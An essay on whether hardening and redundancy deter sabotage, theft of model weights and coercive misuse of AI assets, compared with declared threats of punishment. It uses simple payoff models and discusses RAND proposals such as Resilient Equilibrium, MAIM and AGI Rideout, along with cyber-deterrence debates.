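# Whether hardening and redundancy of AI systems deter sabotage and coercive misuse

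## How an attack can be discouraged: lower gains or threatened penalties

Deterrence means persuading someone not to attack by making the attack seem not worthwhile. The idea comes from military strategy and the study of crime, and it applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because the firms that develop AI now own things that others would like to steal, wreck or hold to ransom. A defender can protect the asset or make its loss matter less, so that an attacker has little to gain. A defender can also threaten the attacker with prosecution, sanctions or a counter-strike. Money and official attention devoted to one approach are unavailable for the other, and researchers disagree about which deters more.

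### The assets and the attackers

AI developers concentrate a great deal of value in a few places. The most visible are data centres, which house many thousands of specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. A developer creates a model there in a training run, which takes weeks or months. During the run, the chips adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Staff are also an asset, since some of them hold passwords and undocumented know-how. Customer access is another asset, because most people use a model through an online account, and an account may be all a criminal needs to get the model's help.

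Sabotage is deliberate damage to these assets or interference with how they work. It can be overt, such as a missile strike on a data centre, or covert, such as a change to training data that makes a model perform worse without its developers knowing why. Stealing weights damages nothing, but thieves and covert saboteurs have to get past many of the same guards and passwords, so any account of one has to cover the other.

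Coercive misuse has two senses. In the first, an attacker threatens an AI asset, or the people who run it, to extract a concession, such as a ransom for not shutting down a data centre. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Schelling argued that such a threat works only if the victim knows what the attacker wants, believes that giving in will avert the harm, and prefers the concession to the harm. Spare capacity reduces the harm, so a developer that has it can refuse a demand that a rival with a single building would have to meet. A thief who threatens to publish stolen weights can hardly prove that no copy remains after the ransom is paid, so paying is a poor way to prevent publication.

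In the second sense, the attacker uses the AI system as a weapon instead of targeting it. A customer might use a model to run an extortion scheme, or an executive or official might use one to intimidate opponents and take power they were not granted. Spare data centres don't prevent this, and may even help the attacker by keeping the system running. The relevant protections are access controls and institutional hardening. Access controls are the rules and technical checks that determine who may use a system and for what. Institutional hardening covers vetting, divided authority, audits and similar rules that stop one person or faction from misusing an organisation's systems.

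The attackers differ in what they want and in how far anyone can reach them:

- States have the largest budgets and may care about a rival's AI project for reasons that have nothing to do with money. Courts seldom get hold of their officers, though sanctions and counter-strikes can hurt the state itself.
- Criminals mostly want money and can take it from somebody else if one target proves difficult.
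- Insiders begin on the far side of the outer defences, so their chance of success is high. Their employer also knows their names and where they live.
- Customers have legitimate access and abuse it. The provider can close an account within minutes, and the customer may be able to open another almost as fast.

### Snyder's distinction

The standard names for the two approaches come from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who used them in a 1959 research monograph and then in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). He was writing about the defence of Western Europe, where deterrence by denial relied on the capacity to stop an enemy from taking territory and deterrence by punishment relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) describes the contrast more generally, saying that a defender can stop the attack from succeeding or impose penalties far greater than anything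 the aggressor hopes to gain. For AI assets, deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed or to gain much, and deterrence by punishment means discouraging it by threatening penalties afterwards.

Hardening and redundancy both serve denial. Hardening makes a target more difficult to break into, damage or subvert, as when a developer encrypts a model's weights or a data centre operator buries power lines. Redundancy is spare capacity or extra copies that let a system keep working after part of it is lost. It is one source of resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover quickly.

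The two forms of deterrence also differ in how believable they are. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, punishment threatens high damage that the attacker has difficulty estimating, and the defender is generally unlikely to carry out the threat because retaliation on that scale invites retaliation in return. Under denial, the damage is smaller, easier to calculate and much more likely to follow. *The case for deterrence by denial* (The American Interest, 2015) argues that denial is more certain because resistance begins when the invader makes physical contact, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether the provocation was grave enough. A locked door also works without such a decision, whereas sanctions require one.

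The article also distinguishes denial from a tripwire, a small force whose only purpose is to trigger retaliation if attacked. A hidden marker that lets a developer recognise its own stolen weights is a tripwire, because it helps considerably to identify the thief but does not stop the theft. Other measures serve both functions. A log of who opened which file can expose an intruder in time to block the copy, and it can also serve as evidence a year later. Yamashita notes that Snyder conceded that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between the two functions.

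### The attacker's sum

A short formula shows where each measure acts. An attacker who weighs gains against losses goes ahead if

pB − C − qL > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and B is the gain if it does. C is what the attacker gives up to mount it, which may include money, months of work, a software flaw that can be exploited only once, or an agent whose cover is blown. q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, whether or not the attack succeeds, and L is the penalty. Hardening lowers p and raises C, redundancy lowers B, and punishment raises qL.

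The reasoning follows the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. This expected utility is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of conviction (q in the attacker's sum), Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms and U is the offender's utility from income. For a risk-neutral offender, this reduces to Y − pf. Replacing Y with pB − C and the expected punishment pf with qL gives the attacker's sum.

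Military writers have used a more compact version. Yamashita reproduces one by the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, R is the damage the aggressor expects to suffer, and B and C are again benefit and cost. The formula uses one probability for both success and punishment, so the aggressor gets the benefit only if no retaliation comes. This assumption suits an invasion better than a theft, because someone who steals model weights may keep them and face an indictment two years later, or may fail and never be identified. A model of theft therefore needs separate probabilities for success and punishment.

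Suppose an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of success, a gain of 100, a cost of 20, a 30 per cent chance of punishment and a penalty of 50. The figures are invented and the units arbitrary. The expected net gain is (0.6 × 100) − 20 − (0.3 × 50) = 25, so the attack goes ahead. The table shows what happens when the defender or the attacker's motive changes.

| Case | p | B | C | q | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
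| Starting point | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 50 | +25 |
| Hardening | 0.35 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 50 | −10 |
| Redundancy | 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.3 | 50 | −11 |
| Heavier penalty | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 140 | −2 |
| Surer penalty | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 0.9 | 50 | −5 |
| Determined attacker, hardening | 0.35 | 400 | 30 | 0.3 | 50 | +95 |
| Determined attacker, redundancy | 0.6 | 160 | 20 | 0.3 | 50 | +61 |
| Determined attacker, both | 0.35 | 160 | 30 | 0.3 | 50 | +11 |
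| Second target, unprotected | 0.6 | 70 | 20 | 0.3 | 50 | +7 |

Either protective measure is enough to stop the first attacker. Punishment alone must outweigh an expected profit of 40 before penalties, so the penalty L must be above 133 if q stays at 0.3. If better investigation raises q to 0.9, a penalty above 44 is enough. The case for punishment therefore depends heavily on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack well enough to act on it.

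In the formula, tripling q has the same effect as tripling L. Becker showed that real offenders respond equally to both changes only if they are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to the certainty of punishment, and people who dislike it respond more to the severity. The early studies he cited, which used American state data on seven felonies, usually found that certainty had the larger effect.

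Hardening and redundancy deter attacks in the table partly because of the existing penalty, worth 15 in expectation. Without it, the attacker would still expect to gain 5 against a hardened target and 4 against a redundant one, so both attacks would go ahead. Hardening also lowers the penalty needed for deterrence. At the old odds of punishment, a penalty above 17 is enough for a hardened target, while an unprotected target needed 133. On these numbers, a modest threat and moderate protection together deter an attack that neither would deter alone, although a defender willing to pay for both hardening and redundancy could do without the threat (14 − 30 = −16).

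How much redundancy reduces an attacker's gain also depends on what the attacker wants. B falls from 100 to 40 for a saboteur who wants to stop a service, because most of it keeps running from another site. A thief gains as much from one of several copies of the weights as from the only copy. Extra copies may even help the thief. If two sites each offer an independent 35 per cent chance of success, a thief who tries both has a 58 per cent chance of getting the weights from at least one, but must also spend resources on the second attempt.

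### Attackers who come anyway

The determined attacker in the table, perhaps a government convinced that a rival's AI project threatens its survival, values the target at 400. Hardening alone leaves the attack well worth making, as does redundancy alone, even assuming that spare capacity again removes 60 per cent of the gain. With both in place the sum is still +11, and a penalty (L) above 87 would be needed to deter the attack. Without either protection, L would have to exceed 733.

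Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) found much the same pattern among states in *What Deters and Why*, a RAND Corporation report on American efforts to protect other countries from invasion. They concluded that weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter, while intensely motivated ones, whose sense of threat verges on paranoia, can be impossible to deter. They also judged that aggressors act out of desperation more often than opportunism.

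Comparing the sum with zero assumes that an attacker loses nothing by not attacking. A desperate state that expects to be 30 points worse off if it leaves a rival's project alone will attack whenever the sum is above −30, so neither the −10 from hardening nor the −11 from redundancy will deter it. Mazarr and colleagues therefore recommend combining threats with reassurance, so that an attack seems unnecessary. Reassurance reduces the loss that the attacker expects from doing nothing.

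The last term of the sum has little effect on other attackers. Trager and Zagorcheva, in *Deterring Terrorism*, set out the usual reasons for thinking terrorists cannot be deterred, including that some are willing to die and that they lack a "return address" for retaliation. Willingness to die makes L much less of a deterrent, and the missing address brings q close to zero. Better attribution helps only with the missing address.

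Hardening one target can also lead an attacker to choose another. The last row of the table gives a second target, worth 70 and with no new protection. Before hardening, an attacker who could make only one attempt would choose the first target, which yields +25, over the second, which yields +7. After hardening, the first yields −10 and the second still yields +7, so the attacker chooses the second. Researchers call this displacement, and how often it happens is an empirical question. In the example, the owner of the first target has succeeded completely. Society as a whole has also gained, but by less than the owner's records would suggest, because someone else now suffers an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

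### Deterring an attack and defeating it

According to Yamashita, Snyder distinguished deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. Deterrence therefore depends on the attacker's own estimate of every quantity in the attacker's calculation, and those estimates may be wrong.

If a developer secretly hardens its systems so that the true figures are p = 0.35 and C = 30, an attacker who still believes they are 0.6 and 20 expects +25 and goes ahead. The attack then fails 65 times in 100, so the hardening protects the system without deterring the attacker. A convincing bluff deters attackers without protecting the system, until one of them tests it. The American Interest accordingly requires that an enemy know what the defender can do. But a detailed public description of a developer's security would also help an intruder to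 plan. The developer can instead publish an outside auditor's verdict and withhold the details, though this is less persuasive. Redundancy is easier to advertise, because learning that a service has a second site gives a saboteur a reason to stay away, though it may also reveal where that site is.

The difference between lowering gains and threatening penalties matters most after deterrence has failed. Hardening still stops some attackers, and redundancy still limits the damage. Punishing an attacker may strengthen the next threat of punishment, but it does not restore a destroyed training run or recover stolen weights.

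### Attacks that never happen

A defended data centre may have no recorded attacks because of its defences. It is also possible that nobody wanted to attack it, that those who wanted to lacked the means, or that they chose another site. Covert sabotage or theft may also have happened without anyone noticing. The records would show no attack in any of these cases, so they cannot be used to tell which one occurred.

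Mazarr and colleagues coded 39 cases of American-led deterrence since 1945 and studied four episodes in depth, including Berlin in the early Cold War and Kuwait in 1990. They found no failure in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent. This suggests that clarity helps deterrence, but a failed commitment tends to look unclear in hindsight, and a case counts as a success even if the supposed aggressor was never going to attack. A record showing that an attacker drew up a plan and why they dropped it would be stronger evidence, but states rarely release such records and criminals rarely keep them.

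Data on the attacks that occur can be misleading about deterrence. Suppose that 100 groups would attack a developer in a given year and that 60 would succeed. The developer hardens its systems, and 90 of the groups give up. The ten that remain are likely to be the best funded and most skilled, so perhaps six of them still get in. The success rate is still 60 per cent, although successful attacks have fallen from 60 to six. An analyst who looked only at the rate would conclude that the money had been wasted. The fall in numbers is not enough to show that hardening deterred the groups, because they may have lost interest for some other reason or been busy with a competitor. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst would need to compare the developer with similar targets that did not improve their protection, and check whether attacks on those targets rose.

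## The case for hardening and redundancy first

Several RAND researchers think that protection should be the main deterrent to attacks on AI projects. They worry most about preventive attacks, which a government makes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A government might attack because it fears that its rival is close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It might also attack out of fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that matches or beats people across a broad range of important work.

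### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sets out the fullest version of this view. He offers it as an alternative to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that does. Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium and gives it four elements:

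- Restraint and reassurance: the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- Intelligence and awareness: the United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, watches for misuse and loss of control, and improves its ability to attribute attacks.
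- Continued investment: it keeps developing and using AI so that it never falls far enough behind to act out of desperation.
- Resilience: it makes its AI industry, and society more widely, able to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr treats resilience as the most important element. For the AI industry, he lists concealment, dispersal, active defence against physical and virtual attack, hardened sites and redundancy. Concealment, active defence and hardening lower an attacker's chance of success, while dispersal and redundancy reduce the gain from a successful attack.

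The wider programme covers power and water systems, cybersecurity, disaster recovery, public training and practice at working with damaged systems. Mazarr includes it because he expects a long series of separate shocks, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a model that causes unintended harm. Few of these would come from a rival government, so threatening Beijing would do little to prevent them.

On its own, the promise of restraint is the weakest of the four elements. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but in a single round both countries choose sabotage. Repeated rounds can change the result, because each side then has future cooperation to lose.

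Resilience can change it too. In an invented example, each country gains 10 from its own AI progress, loses 6 if the other sabotages it, gains 4 from the other's setback and loses 1 by carrying out sabotage. The table gives one country's result, first with neither country protected and then with both protected well enough to avert 80 per cent of the damage. It leaves out the cost of protection.

| This country | The other country | Neither protected | Both protected |
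|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Holds back | Sabotages | 4 | 8.8 |
| Sabotages | Holds back | 13 | 9.8 |
| Sabotages | Sabotages | 7 | 8.6 |

Without protection, a country's payoff is always 3 higher if it sabotages than if it refrains, so both do and end up with 7 each. With protection, the payoff is 0.2 higher for refraining, and each government can keep its promise out of self-interest. If the protection averts less than three-quarters of the damage, however, the saboteur's gain still exceeds the cost of 1.

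### Forces that survive a first strike

Mazarr bases his argument on the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither side could disarm the other by striking first, because enough weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. He thinks this kept the peace, and that MAIM reverses the lesson by making the threat of a first strike permanent.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn this balance. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. This would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the attack's chance of success. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, hide more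 weapons or disconnect control systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that a country with AGI would have only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a government that is losing the AI race has less to fear from waiting, and so less reason to attack.

The Cold War comparison supports a narrower claim than the one Mazarr needs. Hardened silos and hidden submarines protected weapons meant for retaliation, while the cities on both sides stayed exposed. This is good evidence for protecting the means of retaliation, but weak evidence that spare data centres deter anyone by themselves. The comparison applies to a data centre only if the country needs it to strike back. This is consistent with Mazarr's wording, since he wants the United States to keep an ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools".

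### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also start from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly enough that a rival is not tempted to use them. Their aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. They do not offer a plan for winning the race to AGI or for slowing it.

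Putting hardening and redundancy first is a hedge against optimistic assumptions. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's assessment of the strategy, lists them: the United States gets to AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals refrain from preventive attack, the lead lasts, and society copes with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but a policy of racing to win depends on all of them, while resilience keeps some value if any of them fails.

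According to the same blogger, Frelinger and Mueller would create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, with the Strategic Capabilities Office coordinating. The blogger doubts that new agencies would speed anything up, because they often bring procurement delays and quarrels over responsibility. Frelinger and Mueller also criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet their own intelligence centre would have to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time to counter them.

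That second task may be easier. Fearon points out that engineering, production and training come between an idea for a weapon and its use, and these stages give an intelligence service more to observe than the training of a model does. They also give the defender time to respond.

### Why defences are easier to believe

One argument for denial is that it is more credible than punishment, which requires the defender to notice the attack, attribute it and then decide to retaliate. If the chances of these steps are 80, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 per cent. If the attacker hides well enough to cut the chance of attribution to 20 per cent, the chance of punishment falls to 8 per cent. Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, describes most protective measures as unconditional, because they are in place before the attack and need none of these steps.

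The difference is largest for small or deniable attacks. Mueller expects American nuclear and conventional forces to discourage a large strike on American AI infrastructure. Such a strike could hardly be anonymous. But a limited or ambiguous attack, below some uncertain threshold, carries little risk of military retaliation. The American Interest makes a similar point about stealthy seizures of territory. Once the aggressor holds the land, the defender must force a withdrawal, and Schelling thought it inherently harder to make an enemy act than to keep it from acting. Stolen model weights are even harder to recover than land, since the thief can keep a copy.

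Defences are also easier to demonstrate. *Beyond deterrence* notes that a state can use an exercise to show what it can block, but has difficulty proving that it is willing to punish. An AI company could similarly shut down one data centre in a public test and let customers see their work continue elsewhere.

Denial deters only if attacks cost the attacker something, a weakness Mueller points out in a footnote. Suppose a hacking attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 1. With no expected penalty, the attacker gains 1 on average from each attempt and so has reason to keep trying. To change that, the defender must reduce the chance of success below 1 per cent, raise the cost of each attempt or add a penalty. Mueller's protective approach also allows a defender to damage the attacker's capabilities before they are used, but doing this to another great power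 risks the war that the defences were meant to avoid.

A second difficulty is that an AI project has many weak points, including chips, power lines, software, suppliers and staff. Mueller warns that protecting most of them may achieve little if the attacker can choose one of the rest. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a book review in the security journal per Concordiam, gives a less demanding standard, which is that defences need only convince a challenger that an attack will fail or bring heavy losses. The two positions are compatible if the remaining weak points do not expose anything vital. For example, a saboteur gains little by reaching only one of ten power lines, but bribing a single administrator may be enough for a thief.

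Defense One's *Six reasons the Pentagon should retire ‘deterrence by denial’* (2023) cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's advances in the South and East China Seas as failures of denial. The article acknowledges that the risk of punishment also failed to deter Russia, so the Ukrainian case is weak evidence for relying on punishment instead. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) criticises strategies that rely mainly on defence and resilience to deter attacks on computer networks, as state-backed attackers rapidly become more skilled.

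### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that protecting AI systems can be worth the expense even if nobody attacks them, which would make protection easier to justify. The pentathlon is five races between countries: to develop AGI, use AI throughout the economy, dominate the world market for it, gain military power from it, and manage its large-scale risks. Jackson expects accidents and misuse to become a regular source of losses, because people are adding unpredictable software to systems that are already complex and closely connected. He therefore expects the country with the largest benefits after subtracting those losses to gain most, even if another country reached advanced AI first.

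Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that adopts advanced AI later than the winner but has 5 per cent lower costs. How soon the runner-up catches up depends heavily on the size of those costs. If, to use invented figures, AI brings each country 100 a year and costs the winner 95, the winner nets 5 a year and the runner-up 9.75. A runner-up that starts two years late then catches up about four years after the winner began. If the winner's costs are only 50, the annual gains are 50 and 52.5, and catching up takes 42 years. Resilience decides the race in Jackson's example because costs consume nearly all the benefit, and it would be only a modest saving if they did not.

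His recommendations mostly concern how people use AI. Firms should limit what software agents can do and how fast. Infrastructure operators should keep manual fallbacks. Data centres should be able to isolate one customer's misbehaving system without shutting down everyone else's, and emergency services should rehearse for AI failures. Most of these measures work even if no one knows whether an accident, a criminal or a foreign government caused the trouble.

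Jackson writes about damage from AI in general and does not show that attackers avoid resilient countries. His argument supports the case for deterrence indirectly. A firm may never learn whether its spending deterred an attack, but if that spending also speeds recovery from ordinary failures, the firm can measure part of the return.

### If progress comes in a leap

Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving through many small and uneven steps. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to master quickly, and that scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would have to make the goods. On that path, no single moment would force a government to choose between attacking and accepting subjugation.

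The anonymous critic of Rideout argues that an AI able to improve itself could extend its owner's lead faster than a resilient rival could adapt, in which case resilience would only postpone the rival's defeat. In a RAND analysis of first-mover advantage, competitors may erode an early lead by investing and imitating, or the leader may entrench its position permanently. Forecasts of the pace of AI progress also differ. In the 2025 volume, Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought that countries would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

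A leap in AI capability would weaken the deterrent effect of redundancy in particular. Spare data centres make sabotage unattractive if it would cause only a few months' delay and that delay matters little. But if those months decide who leads permanently, even a partly successful attack is valuable, and the rival also expects to lose heavily by doing nothing. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could tempt a government to attack, but replies that neither Washington nor Beijing currently seems to expect one, and that awareness and resilience would still reduce the shock if it came. A second reply, based on Fearon's argument, is that a country with secure nuclear forces could fall badly behind in AI and still be too dangerous to conquer.

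Deterrence depends as much on what rivals believe about AGI as on the technology itself. Mueller advises the American government not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, because a frightened rival is harder to deter. He acknowledges that the government has much less influence over these beliefs than companies that attract investors with big promises.

### Who pays

Defenders pay for protection before they know whether anyone will attack. Mueller counts lost efficiency as well as direct expense, since guards, access checks and duplicate equipment all slow research. The more valuable a country thinks it is to reach AGI first, the more it will resent the delay. Threats can look cheaper, because the United States already maintains a large military for other reasons. Frelinger and Mueller nevertheless call Rideout a relatively low-cost strategy. Their anonymous critic finds that description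 poorly supported, given the hardening, dispersal, new agencies and new weapons the strategy involves.

In the sabotage game above, each country gains by protecting itself, whatever the other does, as long as protection costs less than 6. But if protection costs each of them between 3 and 6, and both choose it because it is individually rational, both end up with less than the 7 they would have had under mutual sabotage.

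Private companies have a further reason to spend too little on protection. Jackson recalls a worry after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that firms would neglect protection because a failure at a less careful neighbour could still harm them. He suggests cooperation between firms, government leadership, and liability and insurance rules that reward precautions. Mueller adds that the American AI industry is already large and varied enough to be hard to cripple, so the government can start by having teams play the attacker to find the few vulnerabilities that matter most.

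### How a rival reads the defences

The anonymous critic warns that Chinese leaders might take hardening as a sign that the United States was preparing a bid for dominance. Mueller answers that most protective measures add little offensive power, and that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others. A backup generator, for example, can't be used to attack anyone.

This answer works better for individual measures than for the full strategies. Rideout includes countermeasures against a rival's weapons, and Resilient Equilibrium combines protection with continued investment in AI. To Beijing, a country that hardens its data centres while pushing to stay ahead may look as if it expects to win and wants to be safe when it does. Mazarr relies on public commitments and transparency to counter that impression. Mueller is less hopeful about such commitments, because he expects governments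 to judge a rival by its actions when these conflict with its words. He also accepts that a country cannot maximise both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

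## The case for a declared threat of punishment

Good defences leave a capable attacker free to try again. In the earlier example of a hacking attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a state intelligence service has the resources to make a hundred attempts. Advocates of punishment conclude that attackers will keep trying until they expect to be punished. The expected penalty can be small. In that example, where the prize was worth 100, just over 1 per attempt is enough to deter the attacker.

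The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, gives some support to the case for threatening punishment. He expects defences to work best against criminals and small states, because a major military or intelligence agency will probably get through most of them with time and effort. Threats of punishment can influence both states and criminals, although the difficulty of identifying the attacker delays and weakens their effect.

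### A national strategy for AI assets

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American government adopt a national AI deterrence strategy, meaning a settled policy for discouraging other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI assets or coercing the people who build them.

Gekker and colleagues argue for a declared threat because private companies hold the most advanced AI systems, and Washington has made no clear commitment to protect them or to respond in any particular way to an attack. A foreign government may therefore judge the risk of attacking acceptable. When an attack comes, the United States has to improvise a response and risk escalation without having had the chance to warn the attacker off. Gekker and colleagues also think a declared posture is feasible now, since it requires policy work and diplomacy but no new technology.

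Proponents of a declared threat infer adversaries' expectations from Washington's silence, but offer no direct evidence of those expectations. Individuals already face some consequences. American prosecutors, for example, have convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage involving AI technology. The gap is in consequences for the states that might sponsor such people.

The proposed deterrence strategy ranked first in importance among 68 possible projects. Gekker and colleagues interviewed five experts to draw up an initial list, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated each project from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. The deterrence strategy averaged 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI developers, at 46.75. A label on the deterrence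 section gives the strategy's rank as tenth, but the summary and appendix tables both list it first.

That lead is fragile. Participants could skip projects, and this one's average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people rated it, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one person had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its average would have been 36.89 and it would have ranked seventh.

Some of the authors also have money at stake in the wider agenda. Three work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of AI systems, and two of them own part of it. Another author co-founded a firm that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The authors disclose these interests and name several recommendations that could bring Irregular business, including audits and security standards. They do not name the deterrence strategy,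 and a threat of sanctions creates little work for an auditor, so the conflict matters less here than elsewhere in the agenda.

The strategy did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which accounts for effort and how many people are already working on a problem. It scored 0.18, against 2.29 for a shared library of security guidance. No office in Washington is currently responsible for producing such a strategy, and the work would involve the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and at least four government departments.

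### A classified plan and a public warning

Under the strategy, a detailed and largely classified plan would guide officials after an attack, and a short public statement would warn adversaries in less specific terms.

Gekker and colleagues want the response to depend on how serious the act is, and they distinguish the theft of model weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks through suppliers and coercion of staff. They mention economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, but leave the question of which response fits which act for later research. Nye describes a ladder of responses, devised by the cyber-conflict researcher Martin Libicki, that rises from diplomatic and economic measures through cyberattacks to physical and finally nuclear force.

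The four kinds of act do not fit neatly on such a ladder. In Nye's account of the law, a cyber operation counts as an armed attack only if it destroys property or injures or kills people. Hackers who disabled a cooling system and burned out thousands of chips might meet that standard, but a thief who copied the weights would not, even if the weights were worth more than the chips. Coercion may be even harder to place, because a threat to an engineer's relatives abroad might not leave a trace on any computer.

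Nye warns that if a state sets very precise thresholds for punishment, an opponent can act just below the next one. If Washington announced sanctions for stealing a complete set of model weights, for example, a spy could take the training methods instead. But Nye also reports the view that deterrence only works if a state is clear about what it is trying to deter. Gekker and colleagues try to address both concerns by making clear which acts are forbidden while keeping the exact response secret.

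A short public warning has worked before. At the start of the Second World War, President Roosevelt declared that the United States would not use chemical weapons unless its enemies did so first. Nye credits the threat of retaliation with deterring Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain or the United States. But Japan used them against China, and Nye concludes that deterrence largely succeeded only where the intended victim could retaliate.

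### What a threat needs

According to Nye, attribution has to satisfy three audiences. The defending government wants high confidence before it acts, and can combine technical evidence with other intelligence. The attacker knows what it did but cannot know how much the defender has found out. The public at home and abroad may need convincing that retaliation is just. Gekker and colleagues think the American government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation, but has more trouble proving it publicly.

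The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows that publicly proving who was responsible can expose intelligence sources. The American government blamed North Korea while trying to avoid revealing how it knew, and many technical experts were sceptical. Scepticism fell after a press leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks, but the leak exposed a valuable source. Acting quickly on weak evidence, however, risks punishing the wrong party. Many people blamed Russia for a theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the Justice Department identified a criminal gang in 2015.

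A victim can punish an attacker without knowing who it is by publishing the attacker's code, so that everyone can repair the flaw it exploits. The attacker then loses an expensive tool.

The defender also needs the resolve to act. Threatening retaliation on behalf of a private company is like promising to defend an ally, and Nye recalls Europeans asking whether Americans would trade New York for Berlin. American troops in Berlin made the promise more believable because a Soviet seizure of the city would have killed some of them. Similarly, a threat to retaliate for an attack on a data centre is more credible if the government runs its own work there. The companies may be less resolute. Nye notes that some corporations fear reprisals and find it cheaper to absorb losses from theft, and an AI company with customers or suppliers in the attacker's country would have the same reason to object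 to retaliation.

A penalty can be too light or too severe. An attacker can treat a small fine as the price of the model weights. Gekker and colleagues want penalties that hurt the attacker without undermining the United States' international legitimacy or starting a spiral of escalation.

A threatened penalty deters only if the attacker can avoid it by not attacking. Suppose a state expects sanctions worth 50, with a 90 per cent chance of suffering them if it steals the weights and a 60 per cent chance if it does not, because relations are already bad. Its expected loss is 45 if it steals and 30 if it does not, so the deterrent effect is only the difference, 15. Punishing states for attacks they did not commit weakens deterrence in the same way. A state already at war with the defender may also expect retaliation whatever it does. At the extreme, the defender's penalties may provoke the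 attack. Nye attributes Pearl Harbor partly to the American embargo on exports to Japan, which left Japanese leaders afraid that their country would be strangled if they did nothing.

The closest precedent for deterring the theft of model weights met these conditions reasonably well. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing intellectual property through computer networks. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues, and the indictment at first seemed to have backfired. In the summer of 2015 the United States signaled that it was considering further sanctions. That September President Xi agreed with President Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. The United States had named the culprits and shown that it would act, and China still had a large trading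 relationship to lose.

The precedent provides clearer evidence of what China said than of what it did. Nye left open whether the threat would change behaviour across such a large government, and sceptics pointed out that some theft continued. The agreement also covered only theft for economic advantage, so a government that took model weights for its armed forces could call it ordinary espionage, which the United States also practises.

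### The argument over cyber deterrence

The main critics of this approach, the strategist Michael Fischerkeller and the political scientist Richard Harknett, argue in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that a policy of restraint and reaction does not suit computer networks. Fischerkeller gives his reasons in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Deterrence aims to keep the adversary at a distance, whereas connected networks keep everyone in constant contact. Deterrence also requires a known culprit, and skilled intruders can hide. He adds that aggressors have repeatedly gained from attacking while the United States, which adopted a deterrence strategy in 2011, lost ground.

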